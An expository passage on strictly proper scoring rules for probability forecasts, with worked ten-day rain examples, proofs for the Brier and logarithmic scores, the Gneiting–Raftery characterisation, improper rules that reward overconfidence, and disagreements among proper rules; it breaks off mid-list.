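# Strictly proper scoring rules and the Bayesian reading of forecast evaluation

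## What it means to score a probability forecast

A probability forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of an event, stated before the outcome is known. For example, "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" assigns probability 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to no rain. A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number. The average of these numbers over many occasions measures how well the forecaster did. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score must state exactly what she believes. Meteorologists developed the first of these rules to check rain forecasts. Economists now use them to get people to report their beliefs honestly, and statisticians use them to fit and compare models.

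### One outcome and a long record

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and the day stays dry. That does not make the forecast wrong, because it gave a dry day a probability of 0.3, and rain would not have made it right. A single outcome contradicts a forecast outright only if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of zero. Evaluators also can't look up the correct probability afterwards. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, imagine that nature picks a true distribution for each occasion and draws the outcome from it, but they note that this distribution is hypothetical. An evaluator has only the forecasts and their outcomes.

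Many forecasts together can be checked against their outcomes. If the forecaster says 0.7 on a hundred days, and 0.7 is right each time, rain should fall on about 70 of them, give or take five or so. If it falls on only 35, the forecasts are badly wrong, because the chance of so few wet days would be less than one in a billion if 0.7 were right and the days were independent.

Real forecasts can be checked over a long record even though the stated probability changes from day to day and no day repeats. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, code rain as 1 and no rain as 0, subtract each day's stated probability from its outcome, and average the gaps. If the forecasts come from the same overall distribution that generates the weather, the average gap converges to zero with probability 1. This holds for every such distribution, including those in which today's weather depends on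 yesterday's. An average gap that stays away from zero over a long record therefore discredits the forecasts, even though nobody knows the true probabilities. Over a short record, the gap is more likely to be due to chance.

### Ten days of rain forecasts

In this invented example, three forecasters each state a probability of rain for ten successive days. Forecaster A varies the probability from day to day. B always says 0.6. C says 0.98 on day 6, and it doesn't rain. On the other nine days, C says 0.9 or 0.1 and is always on the correct side of 0.5.

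| Day | Rain (1) or none (0) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Write S(P, y) for the penalty that a scoring rule attaches to forecast P when outcome y occurs. Two rules do most of the work in what follows. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

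S(P, y) = −ln P(y).

The other rule comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for exactly this kind of forecast. For a yes-or-no event with stated probability p, the Brier score is the squared difference between p and the outcome:

S(P, y) = (p − y)².

Day 6 was dry, so y = 0. A gave a probability of 0.4 for rain and therefore 0.6 for no rain. A's logarithmic score is −ln 0.6 = 0.511, and A's Brier score is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. B gave a probability of 0.4 for no rain, so B's scores are −ln 0.4 = 0.916 and 0.6² = 0.36. C gave only 0.02 for no rain, so C's scores are −ln 0.02 = 3.912 and 0.98² = 0.960. The same calculations for the other days give the full set of penalties.

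| Day | Log A | Log B | Log C | Brier A | Brier B | Brier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.916 | 0.105 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 3.912 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.960 |
| 7 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
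| 8 | 0.105 | 0.916 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Total | 2.972 | 6.730 | 4.860 | 0.73 | 2.40 | 1.050 |
| Mean | 0.297 | 0.673 | 0.486 | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.105 |

(The totals use unrounded penalties, so adding C's rounded logarithmic penalties by hand gives slightly less than 4.860.) Both rules rank A first, C second and B last. C is much closer to A than to B on the Brier score but roughly midway between them on the logarithmic score, because the logarithmic score penalizes a confident miss more heavily.

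When the forecast concerns a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, the logarithmic score uses the probability density at the observed value. The Brier score extends to this case as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score for the event "the value is at most x", integrated over all x.

### Sign and scale

All these scores are penalties, so lower is better and a perfect forecast scores 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical report behind their 2007 article, use the opposite convention and treat a score as a reward that the forecaster wants to maximize. Under their convention, C's logarithmic total of −4.860 is worse than A's −2.972. Their theory applies to penalties if every inequality between scores is reversed and "convex" is replaced with "concave". Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper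 scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that most recent work has moved to penalties. They remark that "loss function" would then be the better name, but that it is too late to change it.

Published scores can also differ in scale. Brier's original formula adds the squared differences over every category, here "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the figures above. A's mean of 0.073 would become 0.146. Some authors take logarithms to base 2, which turns A's total of 2.972 into 4.287. Neither change affects which forecaster scores better.

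### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated at 0.7 if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she says 0.7. The crudest check compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. It rained on six of the ten days, a frequency of 0.60. B's forecasts average exactly 0.60, A's average 0.55, and C's average 0.668.

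Brier sorted 85 real forecasts by their stated probability of rain and checked how often it rained in each group. It rained after 7% of the forecasts below 0.20, but after only half of those at 0.80 or above. Higher probabilities went with more frequent rain, so the forecaster had some skill, but Brier concluded that the probability scale needed adjusting.

B's perfect average shows the weakness of calibration alone, since B makes no attempt to tell wet days from dry ones and has the worst score of the three. B lacks sharpness, which means how concentrated the forecasts are, whatever the outcomes. C's 0.9s and 0.1s are sharper than B's constant 0.6. Gneiting and colleagues simulated the same problem. In each of 10,000 rounds, one forecaster stated the true distribution for that round, another stated the same long-run distribution every time, and two more made deliberate errors. All four looked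 practically alike on the usual check at the time, which recorded where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. Gneiting and colleagues recommend preferring the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good. The sharpest forecast in the ten-day table, C's 0.98, was also the worst.

A proper score takes account of both qualities in one number, which is why B's good average does not rescue B.

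### Expected scores, odds and p-values

The expected score of a forecast is its average penalty, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.8. If she says 0.8, her expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 1, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Both the logarithmic and Brier scores can be proved strictly proper in a few lines.

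Two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both forecast the same occasions. The ten rain forecasts tabulated in Brier's paper score 0.19, or 0.095 on the scale used here. A's lower score of 0.073 does not make A the better forecaster, because Brier's ten days included three wet ones and the days here include six, and some weather is harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn that, for this reason, a score that looks superior at one place or in one season may look inferior at another.

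Bayesian comparison uses odds. Prior odds are the ratio of the probabilities of two hypotheses before the data are seen, and posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For example, suppose the first hypothesis is that A's probabilities are right, the second is that B's are, and the prior odds are 1 to 1. If it rains on day 1, when A gave rain a probability of 0.8 and B gave it 0.6, the Bayes factor is 0.8/0.6 = 4/3, and the posterior odds are 4 to 3 in favour of A. Bayes factors are connected to logarithmic scores because the factors multiply from day to day while the scores add, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

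A frequentist test starts from one hypothesis instead of two. This null hypothesis is the claim under test, for instance that each day independently has a 0.3 chance of rain. The p-value, which Dawid and Vovk call the observed significance level, is the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. Under this hypothesis, six or more wet days out of ten have probability 0.047, so the p-value of the ten-day record is 0.047 if only an excess of rain counts as extreme. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which would require prior odds and a rival hypothesis.

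### From the Weather Bureau to a general theory

A forecaster whose office grades him may study the grading scheme instead of the weather, and then forecast something other than what he expects. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and wanted a scheme that removed the temptation to do it. Two years later, in 1952, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled framing the problem as how a client should pay a weatherman for advice, so that the payment depends on the stated probabilities and the actual weather and leads the weatherman to reveal what he really thinks. In the paper, McCarthy also asked how to get the weatherman to carry out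 the experiments the client would want. His solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather.

In 1971, Leonard Savage made scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief and uses proper rules to elicit it. Philip Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), an article for the 150th anniversary of the Royal Statistical Society, brought forecasting into the centre of statistical theory. McCarthy and Savage had characterised proper rules for finite lists of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery then did so for outcomes of any kind. Applications were multiplying meanwhile, and *An Overview of Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Carvalho, 2016) analysed 201 articles from 1950 to 2015, most often about weather and climate, prediction markets,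 psychology or energy. Public forecasting tournaments also use proper rules, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score.

### Two questions about a record

Dawid treats any statistical method as a forecaster and judges it only by its successive one-step-ahead forecasts and the outcomes, regardless of whether the theory behind the forecasts is true. He named this approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential".

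In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid distinguishes absolute from comparative assessment of forecasts. Absolute assessment tests whether a forecaster's record is believable, in the sense that the outcomes look like what the stated probabilities would produce. It requires only one forecaster, whose own probabilities serve as the null hypothesis. Comparative assessment determines which of two forecasters did better. It requires a second forecaster and either a scoring rule or a Bayes factor, and it gives an answer even if neither forecaster is believable.

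B passes the crudest absolute check perfectly but still scores worse than both A and C. A and C are harder to rank. C had the lower penalty on seven of the ten days and tied with A on two more, yet A's logarithmic total is lower by 1.888, entirely because of day 6. We cannot tell from the total score alone whether that gap reflects A's better judgement or one unlucky dry day for C.

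## Checking that a scoring rule rewards honest forecasts

A's lead over C on the logarithmic score would mean little if a forecaster could lower her expected penalty by stating a forecast she did not believe. We can check a rule for this weakness before scoring any forecasts, and for a yes-or-no event the check takes a few lines of algebra.

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q, and states p. Her expected penalty is

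E(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

A proper rule makes E(p, q) smallest at p = q for every q, and a strictly proper rule makes it smallest only there.

### Proofs for the Brier and logarithmic scores

For the Brier score, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which multiplies out to p² − 2pq + q. Adding and subtracting q² gives

E(p, q) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't contain p, so the forecast doesn't affect it. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

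For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected penalty has its only minimum at p = q. This also holds at the endpoints, because a forecaster who reports 0 or 1 without being certain has an infinite expected penalty, while one who is certain and says so has an expected penalty of zero.

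A forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 expects these penalties:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.220 | 0.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.300 | infinite |

Both columns are lowest at 0.7 but change little near it. Misstating the probability by 0.1 raises the expected Brier score by only 0.01, and rounding 0.68 to 0.7 raises it by 0.0004. Strict propriety ensures that the honest forecast has the best expected score, but it does not guarantee a large penalty for small misstatements.

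The same calculus gives a quick test for any smooth rule. Differentiate the two penalties with respect to p and see whether some function w(p) satisfies

S′(p, 1) = −(1 − p) w(p) and S′(p, 0) = p w(p).

A differentiable scoring rule for a yes/no event gives a penalty that depends on the forecast p and the outcome. The check is whether some function w makes the penalty's derivative −w(p)(1 − p) when the event happens and w(p)p when it doesn't. If so, the expected penalty for a forecaster who believes the probability is q has slope w(p)(p − q), and the rule is strictly proper whenever w is positive. If no function w satisfies both equations, the rule is improper, because for some belief q the slope at p = q is not zero. For the Brier score w(p) is the constant 2, and for the logarithmic score it is 1/(p(1 − p)).

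### Tangent lines to a concave curve

An honest forecaster with belief q expects a penalty of H(q) = E(q, q), called the entropy of the score. The entropy is q(1 − q) for the Brier score and −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the Shannon entropy, for the logarithmic score. Both are zero when the forecaster is certain (q = 0 or q = 1) and highest at q = 0.5.

Now fix the stated probability p and let the belief q vary. E(p, q) is then a straight line in q, running from S(p, 0) at the left edge of the graph to S(p, 1) at the right edge. If the rule is proper, the line never passes below the curve H, because H(q) is the smallest expected penalty available to someone with belief q. The line meets the curve at q = p. A curve with such a line at every point is concave, and where the curve is smooth the line is its tangent. The penalties are therefore the heights at which the tangent at p meets the two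 edges:

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p)

S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p).

Conversely, any smooth concave curve between 0 and 1 gives a proper scoring rule. The scores for a forecast p are the heights, at 0 and 1, of the curve's tangent at p. The rule is proper because tangents to a concave curve never pass below it.

The function H(p) = p(1 − p) has slope H′(p) = 1 − 2p. It gives the Brier score, since S(p, 1) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)² and S(p, 0) = p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p) = p².

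For example, Shannon entropy gives the logarithmic score. Its slope is ln(1 − p) − ln p, so in S(p, 1) the terms in ln(1 − p) cancel, leaving −p ln p − (1 − p) ln p = −ln p. In S(p, 0) the terms in ln p cancel, leaving −ln(1 − p).

On C's bad day, the forecast was 0.98, where the Brier curve has height 0.0196 and slope −0.96. Going back to the left edge, the tangent rises by 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.9408 and reaches 0.960, which is C's penalty in the table of scores. The logarithmic curve is much steeper at 0.98, with slope −3.892, and its tangent reaches the left edge at 3.912.

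The function w in the quick test is the negative second derivative of H, w(p) = −H″(p). A small misstatement worsens the expected score more where H bends more sharply. If H is straight over an interval, misstatements within that interval don't change the expected score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

Rules that are proper but not strictly proper arise from ordinary decisions. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, starts from a list of possible acts and the loss from each act under each outcome. The penalty for a forecast is the loss from the act that has the smallest expected loss under that forecast. A forecaster who misstates her belief cannot end up with an act that she expects to be better, so the rule is proper. For example, if carrying an umbrella brings a loss of 1 and getting soaked without one brings a loss of 4, carrying the umbrella is best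 whenever the probability of rain, q, is above 0.25. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 lead to the same act and the same penalty, so the rule is not strictly proper. Its entropy is the smaller of 4q and 1, which is piecewise linear with a kink at 0.25.

### The characterisation theorem

Gneiting and Raftery proved the same result for outcomes of any kind, including quantities and vectors. They work with a convex class of distributions, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. They call a scoring rule regular if an honest forecaster's expected penalty is always finite and a dishonest forecaster's is either finite or plus infinity. In penalty form, the theorem is as follows.

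A regular scoring rule is proper if and only if there is a concave function H on the class such that

S(P, y) = H(P) + h_P(y) − E_P[h_P(Y)],

where E_P denotes an average over outcomes Y drawn from P, and h_P is a supergradient of H at P. The rule is strictly proper if and only if H is strictly concave.

A supergradient takes the place of the tangent's slope. It is a function h_P of the outcome such that H(Q) ≤ H(P) + E_Q[h_P(Y)] − E_P[h_P(Y)] for every Q in the class. At a kink there are several supergradients, and any of them can be used.

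For the first half of the proof, suppose that S has the stated form. A forecaster who believes Q and states P expects the penalty H(P) + E_Q[h_P(Y)] − E_P[h_P(Y)]. If she is honest, then P = Q, the last two terms cancel, and she expects H(Q). By the supergradient inequality, H(Q) is no larger than the penalty she expects from stating any other P, so the rule is proper.

Suppose that S is proper, and let H(Q) be the honest forecaster's expected penalty. Because S is proper, H(Q) is the minimum of E(P, Q) over all P. For each fixed P, E(P, Q) is linear in Q, because the average over a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their averages. A pointwise minimum of linear functions is concave, so H is concave. For the supergradient, let h_P(y) = S(P, y). Its average under P is H(P), so the formula holds, and the supergradient inequality becomes H(Q) ≤ E(P, Q), which is true because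 S is proper.

A strictly concave H makes the rule strictly proper. If some P other than Q did as well as Q for a forecaster who believes Q, the flat surface touching H at P would also touch it at Q, and H would be straight between them, which strict concavity rules out. Conversely, a strictly proper rule has a strictly concave H, which Waghmare and Ziegel show using a mixture of P and Q. If a coin decides which of the two distributions governs tomorrow's weather, a forecaster who hasn't seen the coin states the mixture, while one who has seen it states P or Q. Under a strictly proper rule the better-informed forecaster expects the lower penalty, which is what strict concavity means. For example, if the coin chooses between a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of rain, the uninformed forecaster says 0.5 and expects a Brier score of 0.25, while the informed forecaster expects 0.09.

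Much of this was already known. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's characterisation. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, credits McCarthy with the statement and Hendrickson and Buehler with the proof. Hendrickson and Buehler first extend the entropy from probabilities, which add up to 1, to all positive multiples of them. The penalties are then the slopes of the extended function. Savage also published his formula for finite lists in 1971, but described it as "figurative".

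Gneiting and Raftery removed the need for the extension, shortened the proof to a paragraph, and dropped the restriction to finite lists or densities. Their regularity condition also made Savage's formula rigorous. The logarithmic score needs such a condition because its penalty is infinite when an event the forecaster called impossible occurs.

The theorem requires a convex class of distributions, which excludes the normal distributions, for example, since a mixture of two of them can have two peaks. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) later gave a characterisation that covers non-convex sets. When there are infinitely many outcomes, a concave function may also lack the supergradients the formula needs. *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence* (Ovcharov) gives conditions under which a concave function is the entropy of a proper rule,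 and shows when that rule is unique.

### The cost of a misstated forecast

The divergence of a score is the extra penalty that a forecaster expects if she believes Q but states P:

d(P, Q) = E(P, Q) − H(Q).

On the graph for a yes-or-no event, it is the vertical gap at q between the tangent drawn at p and the curve. For the Brier score the gap is (p − q)², as the first proof showed. For the logarithmic score it is

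d(p, q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. With more than two outcomes, it is the sum of q_j ln(q_j/p_j) over all of them.

A divergence is never negative and is zero when P = Q, but it is not in general a distance, because swapping P and Q can change it. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 has an expected loss 0.154 higher than if they had reported honestly, while one who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 has an expected loss 0.116 higher. Under the Brier score, the increase is 0.04 in both cases. Savage showed that, for a yes-or-no event, a symmetric divergence must be a multiple of (p − q)², so the Brier score is essentially the only proper rule that treats the two errors alike.

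The CRPS is also symmetric, because its divergence is the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions, integrated over all x. Its entropy is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws from the distribution, which for a normal distribution is 0.56 standard deviations. An honest forecaster therefore expects a CRPS proportional to her own uncertainty.

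Choosing a measure of distance between distributions and building a scoring rule from it usually does not produce a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel note that within a large and popular family of such measures, which includes total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event), only the Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from a proper rule.

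### Rules that reward overconfidence

The linear score, the simplest penalty, is one minus the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the penalty is 1 − p if it rains and p if it doesn't. This score is improper. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is q expects a penalty of q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p, so it is always lowest at p = 0 or p = 1. If she believes 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

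In the ten-day table, the linear totals are 2.50 for A, 4.80 for B and 1.88 for C, so the linear score puts C ahead of A, the reverse of their order under both proper rules. C's badly wrong forecast on the sixth day adds 0.98 to the total, less than ten of C's good days would add, so a forecaster can be badly wrong now and then and still score well. B could have cut the linear total from 4.80 to 4.00 by forecasting certain rain every day. The same change would have raised B's Brier total from 2.40 to 4.00 and made the logarithmic total infinite.

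With densities, the linear penalty is minus the density at the observed value. In Gneiting and Raftery's example, a forecaster believes that the outcome follows a standard normal distribution. If she states that distribution, her expected penalty is −0.282. She can lower it to −0.383 by stating a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5, even though this gives no probability to most of what she thinks could happen. The probability score, which meteorologists have used to assess weather forecasts, has much the same fault. It uses the probability that the forecast gave to a small interval around the outcome. Wilson (2008) acknowledged that linear probability scores are not proper, although their simplicity is appealing in practice.

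Statisticians have made a similar mistake in comparing models. The predictive model choice criterion, which two pairs of statisticians put forward in the 1990s, adds up

(μ − x)² + σ²

over the data, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance that the fitted model predicts for an observation x. It looks sensible, since it penalises both bad predictions and vague ones. But suppose the forecaster's belief has mean m and variance v. She expects a penalty of (μ − m)² + v + σ², which is smallest when μ = m and σ = 0. Honesty costs her 2v, and a claim of perfect certainty about the mean costs only v. If two models predict the same means, the one that claims the smaller variances wins, whatever the data are.

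For a yes-or-no event such as rain, the criterion is equivalent to the linear score. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the forecast has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the penalty is (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p on a wet day and p² + p(1 − p) = p on a dry day.

The same quantity is the average squared distance between random draws from the forecast and the outcome, so anyone who evaluates a simulation by averaging the squared errors of its individual runs is using an improper rule. The CRPS avoids this fault by subtracting a correction term. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and x is the outcome, the CRPS equals the average of |X − x| minus half the average of |X − X′|. The subtraction offsets the penalty that the first term puts on an honestly spread-out forecast. Making the same correction to squared distances leaves (μ − x)², which is proper but depends on the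 forecast only through its mean μ.

A strictly proper rule can fail outside the class of distributions covered by its proof. The logarithmic score for densities is meant for outcomes that can fall anywhere on a continuous scale. If instruments record temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree, a forecaster can place tall, narrow spikes of density on the possible readings and make her penalty as low as she likes. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge. It disappears if the forecaster must give probabilities for the possible readings, or if the evaluator uses a score based on cumulative distributions, such as the CRPS.

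### Hedging a skill score

A proper scoring rule stays proper if an evaluator multiplies every penalty by the same positive number, adds an amount that depends only on the outcome, or adds another proper rule. Dividing by an amount that depends on the outcome, as meteorologists do when they compute skill scores, can make the rule improper.

A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference, usually the long-run frequency of the event. For penalties with a best value of zero, it is

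skill = 1 − (forecaster's total penalty) / (reference's total penalty).

A perfect forecaster has skill 1, and one that scores the same as the reference has skill 0. If B's constant forecast of 0.6 is the reference in the ten-day table, the Brier skill is 0.70 for A and 0.56 for C.

For a single day with a reference forecast of 0.3, the reference's Brier penalty is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't. Dividing by these penalties makes an error on a dry day count more than five times as heavily as the same error on a wet day, so the forecaster can raise her expected skill by stating a lower probability of rain than she believes. If she believes the probability is 0.5, she does best by stating about 0.16. Her expected skill is then 0.14, compared with −0.64 if she states 0.5.

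The distortion shrinks when the evaluator computes one skill score over many days, because the reference's total score then varies little relative to its size. Suppose the days are independent, the forecaster believes 0.5 on each, and the reference forecast is still 0.3. If she must give the same forecast every day, her best choice over ten days is about 0.46, which raises her expected skill by only 0.005 compared with forecasting 0.5. Over a hundred days, her best choice is about 0.497, and the gain is less than 0.0001.

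In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), the meteorologist Murphy also found that skill scores are improper for both individual forecasts and collections of forecasts. Scoring individual forecasts may encourage a lot of hedging, but the score is approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more. According to Gneiting and Raftery, a later claim that the Brier skill score is exactly proper rests on unjustified approximations. An evaluator who wants a standardised score for small samples can divide the Brier score by a number fixed before the outcomes are known, which keeps it strictly proper.

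Prizes can also reward dishonest forecasts, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. Suppose two forecasters both believe that rain has probability 0.7, and only the one with the lower Brier score wins a prize. If one reports 0.7, the other can report the same and tie, or report 0.71 and win whenever it rains, a 70% chance. The proofs of propriety assume that forecasters minimise their expected penalty, but these forecasters are maximising their chance of winning.

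### Tuning a weather forecast with proper and improper scores

Bröcker and Smith (2006) argue in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that propriety matters even when the forecaster is a computer model with no motive to hedge, because only proper scores give internally consistent evaluations. In practice, anyone who tunes a model to get the best score under an improper rule will introduce the hedging themselves. Gneiting and Raftery showed how large this effect can be, using real forecasts of sea-level pressure.

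The forecasts came from a University of Washington system that ran one weather model five times, starting each run from a different weather centre's estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Gneiting and Raftery compared the system's 48-hour forecasts with 16,015 observations from the North American Pacific Northwest between January and June 2000. The average of the five runs had a typical error of 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread among the runs was only 2.13 millibars. Such systems often have too little spread for the size of their errors.

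To correct the fault, Gneiting and Raftery used a normal distribution centred on the average of the five runs, with a standard deviation equal to r times their spread. An r of 1 leaves the spread unchanged, and the ratio of 3.30 to 2.13 suggests an r of about 1.55. They then found the r that gave the best average score under each of six rules. These were the logarithmic score, the CRPS, the two improper rules, the quadratic score, which extends the Brier score to densities, and the spherical score, which divides the density at the outcome by a measure of the forecast's overall concentration. The values of r in the table are from their 2005 technical report. The last column is r times 2.13, the typical standard deviation of the resulting forecasts.

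| Scoring rule | Proper? | Best r | Typical standard deviation (millibars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Yes | 2.41 | 5.1 |
| Quadratic | Yes | 2.18 | 4.6 |
| Spherical | Yes | 1.84 | 3.9 |
| CRPS | Yes | 1.62 | 3.5 |
| Linear | No | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Probability | No | 0.02 | 0.04 |

All four proper rules widened the forecasts. The linear and probability scores shrank them almost to a single point, which would have led a meteorologist to conclude that the uncertainty was negligible. The typical error of 3.30 millibars would be about thirty times the stated standard deviation under the linear score, and more under the probability score.

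This result follows from algebra. If the errors are normal with standard deviation s, and the forecast has standard deviation σ, the expected density at the outcome is 1/√(2π(s² + σ²)), which is largest when σ is zero. The expected logarithmic score is, apart from a constant, ln σ + s²/(2σ²), which is smallest when σ = s. The algebra is therefore enough to show that the linear score is improper, but the study's data show that the effect is large in practice.

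Gneiting and Raftery also checked how often the observations fell inside the forecasts' central intervals. The 50% interval contained half of them when r was 1.78, and the 90% interval contained 90% of them when r was 2.11. No single r gave both intervals the right coverage, which suggests that rescaling the spread could not produce the true distribution.

This is also why the four proper rules could disagree. Under a proper rule, the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty. When the truth is not among the candidates, the lowest expected penalty goes to the candidate with the smallest divergence from the truth, and each rule has its own divergence. Minimizing the logarithmic score gave the largest r because the five runs sometimes nearly coincided. Unless r was large, the forecast was then so narrow that it gave a tiny density to the observed pressure.

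## Choosing among the proper scoring rules

Strictly proper rules all rank the true distribution first, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. In the ten-day table, the logarithmic and Brier scores would have ranked B and C in opposite orders if C had said 0.999 instead of 0.98 on day 6, which was dry. C's logarithmic penalty for that day would have been −ln 0.001 = 6.908, raising C's total from 4.860 to 7.856, which is worse than B's 6.730. C's mean Brier score would have risen only from 0.105 to 0.109, still better than B's 0.240.

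### Disagreement with unlimited data

Proper scoring rules can rank two forecasters differently even over a long record. Suppose that the true chance of rain is 0.05 every day, that one forecaster always says 0.001, and that another always says 0.12. In the long run, the forecaster with the smaller divergence from 0.05 gets the better score, but each rule measures divergence differently. The Brier divergence is 0.0024 for 0.001 and 0.0049 for 0.12, so the first forecaster does better on the Brier score. The logarithmic divergence is 0.148 for 0.001 and 0.029 for 0.12, so the second does better on the logarithmic score. Both rankings are reasonable, because the first forecaster is closer in absolute terms but understates the chance of rain by a factor of fifty.

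Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, showed that in the long run all proper scoring rules rank two forecasters the same way if one of them knows everything the other knows, both use correctly specified models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, as at least one does in most practical comparisons, the ranking may depend on the rule.

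Patton simulated 10,000 days of returns that, like those of US stocks, had a longer tail of losses than of gains. One method forecast a normal distribution, which has the wrong shape, with a variance estimated from the previous 100 days. The other used the previous 100 returns themselves as the forecast distribution, which assumes no shape but is noisier. Patton scored both with versions of the CRPS that differ in how much weight they put on low and high returns. The second method scored better by 0.51 when the weight was mostly on low returns, but worse by 0.53 when the weights were equal and by 1.62 when the weight was mostly on high returns.

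Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, found a similar reversal between the two most common rules. They simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products, each the sum of three random stages. One forecaster knew the length of the first stage and forecast the rest correctly. Another knew the first two stages but expected the third to last three times as long as it does on average. The less informed forecaster had the better mean CRPS (0.949 against 1.001), but the biased one had the better mean logarithmic score (1.429 against 1.858). A third forecaster, who knew two stages and forecast the last one correctly, scored best under both rules.

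Patton also compared surveys of expected US inflation over 136 quarters. The surveys ask for a single number, so Patton used a range of loss functions under which the mean is the best answer, just as the forecaster's true distribution is the best answer under a proper rule. Professional forecasters did better than consumers on squared error but worse under functions that penalize overprediction heavily enough. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the comparison is weak evidence about who forecasts inflation better. Patton advises announcing one specific rule in advance, so that forecasters can fit their models to it. Averaging several rules could hide a real advantage on the one that matters to the user.

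### The logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores

Suppose a forecast gives probabilities p₁, …, pₘ to m categories, and category i occurs. The three classical penalties are

logarithmic: −ln pᵢ

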